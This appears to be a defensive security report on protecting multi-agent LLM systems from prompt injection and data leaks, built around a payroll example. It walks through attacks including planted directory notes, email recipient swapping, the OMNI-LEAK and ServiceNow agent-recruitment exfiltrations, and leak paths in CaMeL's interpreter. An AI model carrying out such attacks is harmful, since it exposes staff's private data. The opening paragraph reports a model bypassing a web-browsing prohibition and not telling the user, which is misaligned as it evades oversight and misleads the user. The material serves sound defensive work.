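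A model that resists strangers' instructions may still disobey its developer. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. In one case, with no attacker involved, the model used a command-line program to open web pages despite clear instructions not to, and didn't tell the user. Telling the records agent not to use its web lookup is therefore weaker protection than removing the tool, even if nobody ever plants instructions in the directory.

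A resistant model can justify an exemption where a leak would cost little, but not for agents that handle salaries.

### How often attackers try

A company could also argue that real attacks are too rare to justify the trouble. Google researchers looked for attacks in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. They searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. Many of the first matches were harmless, such as security articles about prompt injection.

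Most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to guide or turn away AI readers. A small number aimed to steal data, and others tried to make an agent delete the user's files. They were mostly simple, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google reported in its April 2026 post that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it didn't give a total, so a designer can't use the figure to estimate how likely an agent is to encounter an attack.

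The survey also has little bearing on the payroll assistant, because Common Crawl leaves out email, internal company records, sites behind a login and most social media. The person who edits the staff directory has a particular target and a reason to want the data, unlike someone leaving a prank on a public page. The SC Media article says that the best-known cases are still researchers' demonstrations and that no company has yet suffered a widely known disaster. This is some reason to start with the agents that hold the most sensitive data, but not to leave the payroll agents unchanged.

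### What published guidance recommends

Security organisations have mostly settled on the same principle. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance from September 2026 by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. They wrote it with three AWS security specialists for companies that already run agents or are building them. They recommend that companies:

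- limit each query to what the user may see, before any data reaches the model;
- keep any single component from combining sensitive data, untrusted content and external communication;
- refuse every tool call unless a policy allows it, which they call the most critical design pattern for agent security;
- send high-impact actions to a person, however confident the system is.

The first measure checks the user's rights, but that check would not stop the payroll leak. The second is stricter than Meta's rule in that it applies to each component rather than to each session. Meta's rule would let an agent browse the web in one session and read payroll in the next. The second measure would forbid that, so saved notes could not carry an attacker's text from one session to the other. Neither the second measure nor Meta's rule covers several agents that pass data among themselves, as the three payroll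 agents do.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, ranks prompt injection as the top threat to AI applications. Its 2025 list for language-model applications also includes excessive agency, which means giving an agent more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. An agent that only needs to read mail but can also send it has excessive agency. David C applies the same principle to untrusted input, with the advice to lower a model's privileges to match those of whoever wrote the text it reads.

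### A decision procedure

The guidance gives designers a test for dangerous combinations but leaves open which part to remove. A designer can work that out for one agent at a time, using the inventory:

1. Mark which properties the agent has in one session. It has [A] if an outsider could have written anything it reads, including its own saved notes. It has [B] if it can read private data or operate a sensitive system. For leaks, it has [C] if it has any communication tool.
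2. If one of the three is missing, the agent can keep its communication tools. Remove any tool its task doesn't use, and check what a stranger could make it change.
3. If the agent has all three and its job is to work with private records, remove communication.
4. If it has all three and its job is to communicate or to act outside the company, remove the private data. Often an ordinary program can supply the one figure the agent needs.
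5. If its job requires both private data and communication, remove the untrusted input. This is realistic only when the agent reads a few sources and the company controls who can edit them.
6. If the task needs all three, don't let one agent do it unsupervised. Divide the task between agents, use a one-way switch, or have a person approve what goes out.

The designer should reassess which agents keep communication tools whenever someone adds a tool, changes who can edit a source, or replaces a model whose resistance to prompt injection influenced the earlier decision.

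Where more than one removal would work, it is usually best to remove a data-handling agent's communication tools, because it is much easier for a reviewer to confirm that a tool is gone than to show that no stranger has ever written in any field the agent reads.

### The three payroll agents

All three agents in the payroll assistant have all three properties, although the orchestrator and the mail agent cannot open the payroll table themselves:

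| Agent | Untrusted input | Private data | Communication | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records agent | Directory notes, web pages | The whole payroll table | Web lookup, the program runner's network access, the contractor's log | All three communication routes |
| Orchestrator | The records agent's answer, which may repeat a planted note | Any salary in that answer | Outside images in the answer window, the contractor's log | Both communication routes |
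| Mail agent | The orchestrator's draft | Any salary in the draft | Email to any address, the contractor's log | Access to individual salaries, and the log |

The records agent clearly falls under step 3 because its job is to read private records. If the tax rates have to come from the web, a separate agent can fetch them. That agent may keep its web tool as long as it never receives payroll data, but it should not write directly to the rates table because of Willison's objection.

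Step 3 also applies to the orchestrator, since its answers can contain salaries. It can still show answers to the payroll officer once the company has turned off outside images and dealt with the log.

Step 4 applies to the mail agent. Its whole job is sending email, so the company should remove its access to the private data and give it only each team's total. The totals are still confidential, and each should go only to the right manager. If the addresses come from the staff directory, anyone with edit rights could redirect a total by changing an address, without having to fool a model. The payroll office should therefore keep its own address list.

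These changes remove the direct routes out, but the orchestrator still writes the mail agent's draft, so salary data could leak the same way it did before. The company has to control what passes between the agents before the mail agent can safely keep its one tool.

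## Splitting the work between an agent that reads and an agent that sends

The payroll assistant leaked salary data even though one agent read the salaries and another sent the email. Splitting the work protects the data only if the designer also limits what the reading agent can pass to the sending agent.

### What can cross between two agents

If the reading agent can pass free text to the sending agent, that text can carry a stranger's instructions or private data, which the sending agent could then send out. Telling the reading agent to pass on only a summary doesn't help, because the model that read the stranger's instructions also writes the summary.

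Passing only fixed-format values between the agents keeps instructions from getting through. Ordinary software accepts a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list, and rejects everything else. A team code, for example, has no room for a request to add a recipient. But a team code or a seven-digit total can still carry a little data, and about 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to reveal a six-digit salary. The designer therefore has to limit both what each hand-off contains and how often an outsider can trigger one.

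A strict format can also leave too much choice. If a field accepts any valid email address, an attacker can use a planted note to choose the recipient. Restricting the field to names from the payroll office's list of managers means the attacker can at most get a message sent to the wrong manager.

A reference is a name that stands for a value the sending model never receives. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a model that outputs an instruction to show "email-summary-1" to the user. The software fills in the text only when it carries out the instruction, so any instructions hidden in the summary never reach the sending model. But a reference can stand for one sentence or the whole payroll table, and the sending model can't distinguish the two, so the design also needs a separate check on where each value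 may go.

Each extra agent also adds hand-offs to check. According to *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), using more agents limits how far data restrictions spread through a system, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Three agents that can all contact one another have three connections, and ten have 45.

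### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six design patterns that address this problem. They share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. To achieve this, each pattern limits the agent's freedom.

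| Pattern | What goes in | What comes out | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The user's request | One or more calls from a fixed list, whose results never return to the model | Nothing, by planting text in the data |
| Plan-then-execute | The user's request, then the results of the planned calls | A list of calls that the model commits to before it reads any data | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
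| Map-reduce | One document for each isolated model | A restricted answer per document, which a program or another model combines | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | The request for a model with tools, untrusted text for a model without | Tool calls that use references | The value behind a reference |
| Code-then-execute | The user's request | A program that calls tools and models without tools | The values that the program handles |
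| Context minimisation | The user's request, then only the query and its result | A query, then an answer that the model writes without seeing the request | The choice of query, and anything planted in the result |

An action selector lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions. A customer-service chatbot, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. The payroll officer could start the monthly job this way, but a button would do the same thing. The pattern gives up most of the flexibility that makes a language model useful.

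Plan-then-execute keeps more of that flexibility. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent first commits to reading the calendar and emailing that one address. A calendar entry written by an outsider can't add a recipient, but it can change the body of the email in any way. In the payroll task, fixing the recipients would keep salaries from reaching a contractor, but a manager who edited a directory note could still receive the whole table in the regular monthly message.

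The protection also depends on how much the planned tools can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that commits to only searching for files and moving them. A planted instruction could still make it find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive.

In one example of map-reduce, an agent collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can write a file that the model wrongly labels as an invoice, but they could also get a file included by submitting a real invoice. The malicious file can't affect how the agent treats the other files.

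In a dual-LLM design, the model that reads untrusted text can't call tools, but it can still write harmful output. If it drafts a reply from the user's private mail, it can hide some of that mail in the draft, which the model with the tools will send without reading. The designer should therefore give the reading model only data that the recipient may see.

Code-then-execute can keep every model away from the data. In one case study, an agent answers questions about a database, such as how salaries are distributed in a department. The model writes the query and the program that analyses the result but never reads the rows, so text planted in the database can't influence it. This also means the model can't judge whether the result answers the question.

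Context minimisation protects against a hostile user. If a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount, the software turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's words before the model writes its reply. This defence would not have helped the payroll office, because the attacker there wrote in the directory and never talked to the assistant.

### How CaMeL works

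In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), a Google DeepMind system that combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns with a check on where each value may go. Willison illustrates it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails or files. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder to it.
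2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step and makes the tool calls itself.
3. To extract the address, the program calls a quarantined model, which has no tools. That model reads the email and returns a value in the format of an email address. The interpreter stores the value in a variable that the planning model never sees.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Values derived from others inherit their tags, so the address counts as untrusted because it came from the email.
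5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that inspects the tags on everything the call would use. The policy for sending mail might require a trusted recipient. If Bob's address is already on a trusted list, the reminder goes out. If it is not, the system can ask the user.

CaMeL calls its tags capabilities. They describe data, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which grant access.

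The dual LLM pattern on its own covers only the first three steps, and an attacker can get round it. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes can replace the address with their own. The plan then runs exactly as the planning model wrote it, but the document goes to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows a similar gap in a computer-checked model, where a quarantined model copies private notes into a reply that the plan then sends. With CaMeL-style tags, the same plan never sends the notes, whatever the quarantined model writes. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an injection that reaches the quarantined model can change only the value of a variable, and CaMeL's policies control how the program may use that value.

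Separating the models also keeps salaries from the company that hosts the planning model, which would see only the payroll officer's request. The quarantined model has an easier job, so it can be smaller and run on the payroll office's own machines. It might be an open-weight model that follows most injected instructions. Planted text could then corrupt the values it returns, but the model would have no tool for sending them anywhere.

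Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" lists this among CaMeL's main limitations, along with users tiring of approval requests.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in four simulated settings: office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel. Each run pairs a task with an attack hidden in something the agent reads. The benchmark records whether the agent finished the task and whether the attacker reached the goal.

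*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports the CaMeL paper's results for two models. With OpenAI's o4-mini, CaMeL completed 62.5% of banking tasks, 81.4% of office tasks, 68.6% of Slack tasks and 74.3% of travel tasks. One of 963 attacks succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only about half the banking, office and Slack tasks, and 1.4% of the travel tasks.

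For comparison, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that an undefended agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 78.4% of AgentDojo's tasks when not under attack. The two sets of figures come from different experiments, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

Later tests of CaMeL found similar security but lower task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies off and then on.

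| Test | Policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all settings | As adapted | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

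Few attacks succeeded even without policies, because the split alone stops many. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan for the user's task would never include. Policies matter in the other 47, where the plan includes the action the attacker wants, such as a payment. Garby and colleagues attribute the fall in completed tasks to policies so strict that they make many tasks impossible.

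That fall is weak evidence about a payroll system, because some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on what it says, which requires untrusted text to influence a payment. The monthly email doesn't require that kind of influence if the payroll office supplies the addresses.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo to systems in which an orchestrator divides the work among several agents. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each of five models with CaMeL's policies off, so they tested whether strangers' text could add steps to a plan, but not whether data could go to the wrong place. Averaged over the models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL inside each agent. In every attack that still succeeded with CaMeL, one agent had put untrusted text in its instructions to another.

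The remedy was to split each hand-off into two parts. The first is a message that the receiving agent's planner reads, and the interpreter rejects it if it depends on any tool output. The second is a set of named variables that hold tool outputs, which the planner can refer to but not read. With this change, no attack succeeded against any of the five models.

On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL inside each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The two-part hand-off lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by 0.85 points for those two models. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw the data and couldn't later add a step it needed.

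The extra model calls cost money too. *SPIDES* (2026) applies a quarantined reader to web-browsing agents. An average task run cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer's screen used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A rival design that called the planner again at every step, with the full history, used 29.6 times as many. For a payroll job that runs once a month, these costs would be trivial.

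CaMeL's interpreter also has gaps that the benchmark doesn't test. Garby and colleagues found that a program can reveal a private fact by leaving a value unchanged. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a private condition holds. CaMeL marks the flag as private when the change happens. Otherwise the flag keeps its public tag, although anyone who sees it can infer that the condition is false. They also found that CaMeL retries failed programs outside the part of the system that tracks tags. Each retry can reveal whether a policy blocked the last attempt, and repeated retries could leak a whole secret one bit at a time. Designers who borrow the architecture should keep the programs simple and limit retries.

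### The payroll email under two patterns

In both designs below, the orchestrator becomes a planning model that sees only the payroll officer's request and the tool descriptions. An ordinary mail function replaces the mail agent.

**Code-then-execute.** The planning model writes a program that goes through the payroll office's list of teams, adds up each team's salaries and sends the result:

```
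for team in payroll_office.teams():
    total = payroll.sum_salaries(team)
    manager = payroll_office.manager_address(team)
    mail.send_template("monthly_total", to=manager, total=total)
```

For each team, three things cross to the mail function:

- the name of a template that the payroll office wrote;
- the manager's address, from the payroll office's own list;
- the total, as a number.

No model reads the payroll table or the directory, so the attacker's note can't influence one. The interpreter allows the mail function to use only this template and these addresses, in case the planning model makes a mistake.

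The program must take team membership from the payroll table. If it used the directory, a manager with edit rights could move all but one person out of the team, and the "total" would be that person's salary. This would work even if no model followed a planted instruction. The payroll office also has to decide how to handle teams that really have only one member, since no hand-off format can hide a salary that equals the total.

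**Dual LLM with references.** Suppose the payroll officer also wants each email to include a sentence explaining why the total has changed since last month. The reasons, such as a new starter or someone on leave, are in the directory notes, so a model now has to read text that a stranger could have written.

The program calls a quarantined model once for each team. The model receives that team's two totals and the notes about its members, but no individual salaries. It returns one sentence, which the interpreter stores under a name such as `comment_T07`.

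| Value | What the planning model sees | What the mail function receives | What a planted note can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The name `manager_T07` | An address from the payroll office's list | Nothing |
| Total | The name `total_T07` | A number that an ordinary program worked out | Nothing |
| Comment | The name `comment_T07` | One sentence of plain text | The whole sentence, in that team's email only |

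The interpreter tags the comment with its permitted readers, the payroll office and that team's manager, and refuses to send it to anyone else. It also removes links and images, since either could leak data. An attacker can still get a false explanation to one manager, but the quarantined model has no salary data to leak and the attacker can't choose who receives the comment. If a false explanation is too great a risk, the payroll office can replace the comment with a choice from a list, such as "new starter", "leaver" or "change in pay". Managers would get less detail, but a planted note could only cause the wrong reason to be selected.

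The company also has to review the activity log, which the outside IT contractor can read. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that someone who can read the contents of refused requests can learn private data from them, even though the system sent nothing. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless. The payroll log should therefore record that the interpreter blocked an email, but not its text.

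### Whether anyone uses such designs

Hardly any real product worked this way in April 2026, which is an obvious objection to the design. That month, Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus. None used trust labelling, the category that includes CaMeL. Fifteen asked users to approve actions as they came up, and 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders. Wang and colleagues think labelling failed to catch on partly because it requires users to reason about where data came from, which doesn't match how they think about their work.

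Vendors have since begun to offer some of the parts. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced references and a quarantined model for Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Once a developer turns the feature on, it replaces untrusted tool results with references by default. Microsoft marks the feature as experimental. The feature treats unlabeled tools as trusted and public, so a payroll query without a label would lose its protection. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental label checks, for selected tools only, in the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI.

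Google has adopted less of the design. In the Chrome browser, the planning model still reads web pages, so a page can influence the plan. Google added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which it describes as partly inspired by the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL. According to Google Cloud, the critic sees only metadata about a proposed action and can veto it. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* lists classifiers, link rules and checks on actions among its protections, but the planner still receives outside content after the classifiers scan it.

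The objection therefore still largely holds for general-purpose assistants in late 2026. Their users can ask for almost anything, and a plan made in advance fails when the next step depends on what the agent finds. The payroll email, however, has the same steps and the same kind of recipient every month. Its simpler redesign needs only a query, an address list and a template.

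## How data still gets out through other agents

An assistant that answers varied questions can't be replaced by a fixed program, as the payroll email can. It usually keeps its agents, which still pass each other free text, so taking a communication tool away from one of them can leave the leak unchanged.

### Effective reach

Suppose the company keeps the three original payroll agents, and that the records agent once had a mail tool of its own, which the company has removed. The agents are still connected like this:

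```
directory notes --+
                  +--> records agent <--> orchestrator <--> mail agent --> any mailbox
payroll table ----+
```

The records agent can't send email any more, but the original leak still works, because its answers reach the mail agent through the orchestrator. To see this in advance, a designer needs to know an agent's *effective reach*, meaning every observable sink that the agent can write to itself or that belongs to any agent its messages can influence. It takes four steps to work out:

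1. Draw an arrow from agent $a$ to agent $b$ if text that $a$ writes can enter $b$'s context. Requests, answers and error messages all count.
2. For each agent, list the observable sinks $S(a)$ that its own tools can write to.
3. Follow the arrows from $a$ as far as they go. Call the set of agents found, including $a$ itself, $R(a)$.
4. Combine their sinks:

$$\mathrm{Reach}(a) = \bigcup_{b \in R(a)} S(b)$$

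Removing a tool from $a$ shrinks $S(a)$. It shrinks $\mathrm{Reach}(a)$ only if no other agent in $R(a)$ can write to the same sink. For the records agent, using the inventory from earlier, the results are:

| Who has lost communication tools | The records agent's own sinks | Its effective reach |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Websites, network addresses, the contractor's log | Those three, outside image servers and any mailbox |
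| The records agent | None | The contractor's log, outside image servers and any mailbox |
| The records agent and the orchestrator, with the log also closed to the mail agent | None | Any mailbox |

Even the last row is enough for the original leak.

The same arrows show when agents need judging together. A leak needs the three abilities of the lethal trifecta, which may be spread over an agent $u$ that reads a stranger's text, an agent $p$ that can read private data and an agent $s$ with an observable sink. Influence has to travel from $u$ to $p$, and data from $p$ to $s$:

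$$u \rightsquigarrow p \rightsquigarrow s$$

One agent can fill all three roles, or several agents can share them. In an orchestrator system, every request gets an answer, so information can flow both ways along each link and every agent can reach every other. The condition then holds whenever the group contains at least one agent of each kind. The designer should therefore treat connected agents as a single agent with all their inputs and tools, and apply Meta's Rule of Two to the whole group. Lampson's 1973 transitivity rule placed much the same requirement on ordinary programs.

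An agent that fetches tax rates from the web can pass them to the records agent over a one-way link without giving the records agent a way to send data to the web. But if the orchestrator requests the rates after it has seen a salary, the request can include the salary, so the fetching agent should run on a timer instead of on request.

### OMNI-LEAK

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a system very like the payroll assistant. An orchestrator passes employees' questions to a database agent, which turns them into queries. The orchestrator can also ask a notification agent to send email. The employee database has a public table and a private table that holds Social Security numbers. Access depends on the user, so when an ordinary employee asks a question, the database agent can't read the private table or even discover that it exists.

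The attacker can write to one field of the public table but has no right to the private table. Asking the assistant directly for the private data fails, so the attack depends on a user with more rights triggering text planted in the public field. When a privileged user asks something harmless, such as which department a colleague works in, the database agent may read the altered row. It then uses that user's rights to fetch the private numbers and returns them to the orchestrator with a request to email them. The orchestrator tells the notification agent to send the email.

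The researchers wrote ten planted texts, each in two versions, one for an attacker who knows the database layout and one for an attacker who doesn't. They combined these with five harmless questions, three database sizes (5, 20 or 100 rows per table) and ten repeats, which makes $10 \times 2 \times 5 \times 3 \times 10 = 3{,}000$ runs for each of five models. A run counted as a leak only if the right numbers reached the attacker's address. Runs that sent the numbers to a wrong address didn't count, so the results understate how often private data left the system.

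Their measure is the expected number of user questions per successful leak:

$$Q = \left\lceil \frac{\text{total runs}}{\text{runs with a leak}} \right\rceil$$

A low $Q$ means a vulnerable system. The table gives the range across the three database sizes.

| Model (used for every agent) | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
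| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 at one size, no leaks at the others | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

A few cells differ between the paper's main tables and its appendix (13 instead of 9 for GPT-4.1 mini, for example), but the order of the models is the same. Each combination of database size and attacker knowledge covers 500 runs, and o4-mini leaked data in one of its 500. Hiding the layout helped a little, and database size made no consistent difference.

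Planted text also made GPT-4.1 less accurate on harmless questions. It answered 92–100% of them correctly without an attack and 62–78% with one, so staff might notice a problem before any data left.

How soon a leak happens depends on how often privileged users ask questions that touch the altered row. Naik and colleagues point out that at one leak per 500 questions, a company of 100 people could lose data within five days. That is one such question per person per day, and after 500 questions the chance of at least one leak is $1 - (1 - 1/500)^{500}$, or about 63%. The payroll job runs only twelve times a year, so its chance of a leak within a year would be about 2% at one leak per 500 runs ($Q = 500$), but about 84% at one per seven ($Q = 7$).

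### A weak reader behind a strong orchestrator

Companies often save money by giving the subordinate agents a cheaper model than the orchestrator. Naik and colleagues tried this with their most and least resistant models. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the agents below it, the attacker needed 6 to 16 questions per leak, hardly more than when GPT-4.1 mini ran everything. When they swapped the models, four of the six combinations of database size and attacker knowledge produced no leaks, and in the other two the attacker needed 84 and 250 questions.

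The researchers explain that GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted request when it reported back, so Claude Sonnet 4 saw only what looked like a normal request from a colleague and passed it on. This is one pair of models, but the same thing could plausibly happen wherever one agent summarises for another, which is a problem for designs that rely on a careful central model to supervise the rest. If the company can afford only one resistant model, that model should read the directory notes. An exemption for a resistant model also makes sense only if every agent in the connected group that reads strangers' text runs on one.

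### Removing the notification agent

Naik and colleagues also ran the test with more agents and with fewer. The larger system added a report-writing agent and a calendar agent. The two smaller systems had no notification agent, so the planted text instead tried to get the private numbers copied into the public table, where the attacker could read them. The researchers kept the style and phrasing of the attacks as close as possible to the originals.

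Claude Sonnet 4 had resisted every email attack, but it leaked in the smaller systems:

| Agents present | Where the data was meant to go | Questions per leak, attacker knows the layout | Questions per leak, attacker doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent alone | Public table | 10–15 | No leaks |
| Orchestrator and database agent | Public table | 9–12 | 78–500 |
| Orchestrator, database and notification agents | Attacker's mailbox | No leaks | No leaks |
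| The same three, with report and calendar agents | Attacker's mailbox | No leaks | No leaks |

o4-mini followed a similar pattern. It leaked once in 3,000 runs by email, but needed only 16 to 100 questions per leak when an orchestrator and a database agent could write to the public table and the attacker knew the layout.

In the email runs, Claude Sonnet 4 regularly identified the planted text as malicious. Naik and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that its training had taught it to spot phishing, where a suspicious email address is a strong clue, and that copying data between tables lacked that clue. Whatever the cause, a company that tested this system with email attacks, found nothing and then removed the mail agent would have relied on a result that didn't apply to copying between tables, which was still possible.

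The number of agents had no consistent effect on how easily an attacker could extract data. When the attacker didn't know the layout, putting an orchestrator in front of a lone GPT-4.1 database agent cut the questions per leak from 167–250 to 42–63. The same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly harder to attack. Testing an agent alone is therefore of little use for predicting how it will behave in a group.

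### Newer models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all replaced the models tested in OMNI-LEAK, and their best current models resist injection far better. The closest newer test of a whole orchestrator system is Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, in which some attacks on undefended agents still succeeded.

Newer models tested as single agents still vary widely in how well they resist planted text. In a set of legal-work tasks from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), planted text succeeded 65.0–66.2% of the time against GPT-5.2, 58.1–59.1% against GPT-5.4 and 9.5–12.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. Swapping the recipient of an email, which was also the last step in the payroll leak, was one of the most effective attacks and worked up to 88.2% of the time against GPT-5.2.

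All of these rates depend on the planted texts that the researchers chose. *The Framing Gap* (2026) makes this point about its own results and about benchmarks with fixed wordings in general. Its attacks succeeded against GPT-4o mini 10.0% of the time and never against GPT-4o, but it still advises designers to constrain where data can go or to isolate the ability to send it. OMNI-LEAK's ten texts were also fixed, so the failure of its email attacks against Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't show that the model would resist an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

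### ServiceNow's agents

In OMNI-LEAK, the researchers themselves linked the agents, but links can also appear by default. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT and support tickets, and its Now Assist agents can find and recruit one another when one can't finish a task alone. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for such software, described how its researcher Aaron Costello used this feature to leak data.

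Three default settings made the agents reachable from one another:

- the standard language models supported agent discovery;
- agents published to the same chat channel joined the same team automatically;
- each published agent was marked as discoverable.

Costello published two of ServiceNow's built-in agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and categorises tickets, and the other can read, create and update records in any task table. Costello then made an account that could create tickets but not open other people's, and used it to file a ticket with planted instructions in its description.

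When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with that ticket, the agent recruited the second. The second agent opened a ticket that the low-privileged account couldn't access and copied its contents into the one the account owned. The account's owner could then read them. Both agents ran with the administrator's rights, so every access check passed. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

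The categorising agent had no tool for changing records, but it could reach every ticket the record-management agent could write to by working through that agent. AppOmni likewise says that the tools of all the agents on a team determine the possible damage. In other tests, Costello got agents to grant administrator rights to an account and, where email was enabled, to send data out of the company.

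ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended. It clarified its documentation and, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, emailed customers about the risk, but the feature was still on by default in February 2026. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour is expected under certain default settings and "isn't a bug in the AI", but thinks the feature should be off until a customer turns it on. The AI Agent Index at MIT lists the finding as risk research, not an incident.

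ServiceNow has a reasonable case, since customers buy the feature so that agents can recruit specialists. But an administrator who publishes two harmless-looking agents may not know that this puts them on a team, where one can recruit the other.

Some of ServiceNow's defaults are cautious. Its *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025) shows that the setting that makes every tool in a workflow run without approval is off by default. In the company's chatbot, the software that routes requests decides whether to bring in agents, unless an administrator changes this to "never". However, short-term memory carries over between runs in the same conversation by default.

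The company's other controls mostly act on one agent at a time. According to Chen, a ServiceNow employee, administrators must now specify who can discover and use an agent before they can save it, and the agent inherits the permissions of whoever invokes it unless the administrator chooses otherwise. ServiceNow notes that these access lists control who may start an agent but not what it does once it is running. The lists wouldn't have stopped Costello's test, because the administrator was allowed to use both agents.

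Role masking goes further by limiting an agent to those of the user's roles that an administrator has listed for it. According to ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents*, the feature is on by default, and without it agents inherit all of their user's roles. A mask that kept the record-management agent away from the copied ticket could have protected it. But that agent's job is to read and update tickets, so a mask that let it work normally might also have allowed the leak. ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* (2026), updated in September, advises customers to check that their agents have only the permissions they need. When agents can recruit one another, the check has to cover the whole team's permissions.

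AppOmni recommends separate teams that each contain only the agents for one task, and human approval for tools that change records or send email. It also recommends continuous monitoring, which it sells.

### How the arrangement of agents affects leakage

Data can spread between agents without any attacker. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) covers 485 scenarios from corporate, financial, medical and legal work, each with a protected value and a policy on who could receive it. The researchers kept the tasks and policies the same and changed only how the agents were connected, starting with a coordinator and one worker and then adding agents that weren't allowed to receive the value.

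| Arrangement | Agents | Scenarios in which an added agent received the value, no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 2 | 0% |
| Star, with one coordinator and six workers | 7 | 35.3% |
| Every agent connected to every other | 4, 7 and 10 | 45.6%, 44.1% and 44.7% |
| Hierarchy, with two layers of coordinators above four workers | 7 | 49.9% |

When an adversary targeted the agents' internal channels, the figure for the hierarchy rose to 52.2%. The share of scenarios with at least one unauthorised disclosure anywhere stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, so the arrangement mostly affected who received the value. The zero in the first row is true by definition because the smallest system has no added agents, so the differences among the other rows are more informative. They don't show that larger systems do worse, since ten fully connected agents did no worse than four.

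These results come from one model, Qwen3-32B, and the ranking doesn't hold for the other models tested. Across the larger arrangements, the rate was 57.1–65.8% for GPT-5-mini, 21.4–23.5% for Llama 3.3 70B and 9.3–11.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Only Qwen clearly did worst in the hierarchy. Gemini forwarded structured values, such as salaries, only 0.0–3.7% of the time, but it passed on internal notes 36.4% of the time and criminal histories 63.6% of the time. A payroll office that tests only for leaked salaries could therefore miss leaked comments about staff.

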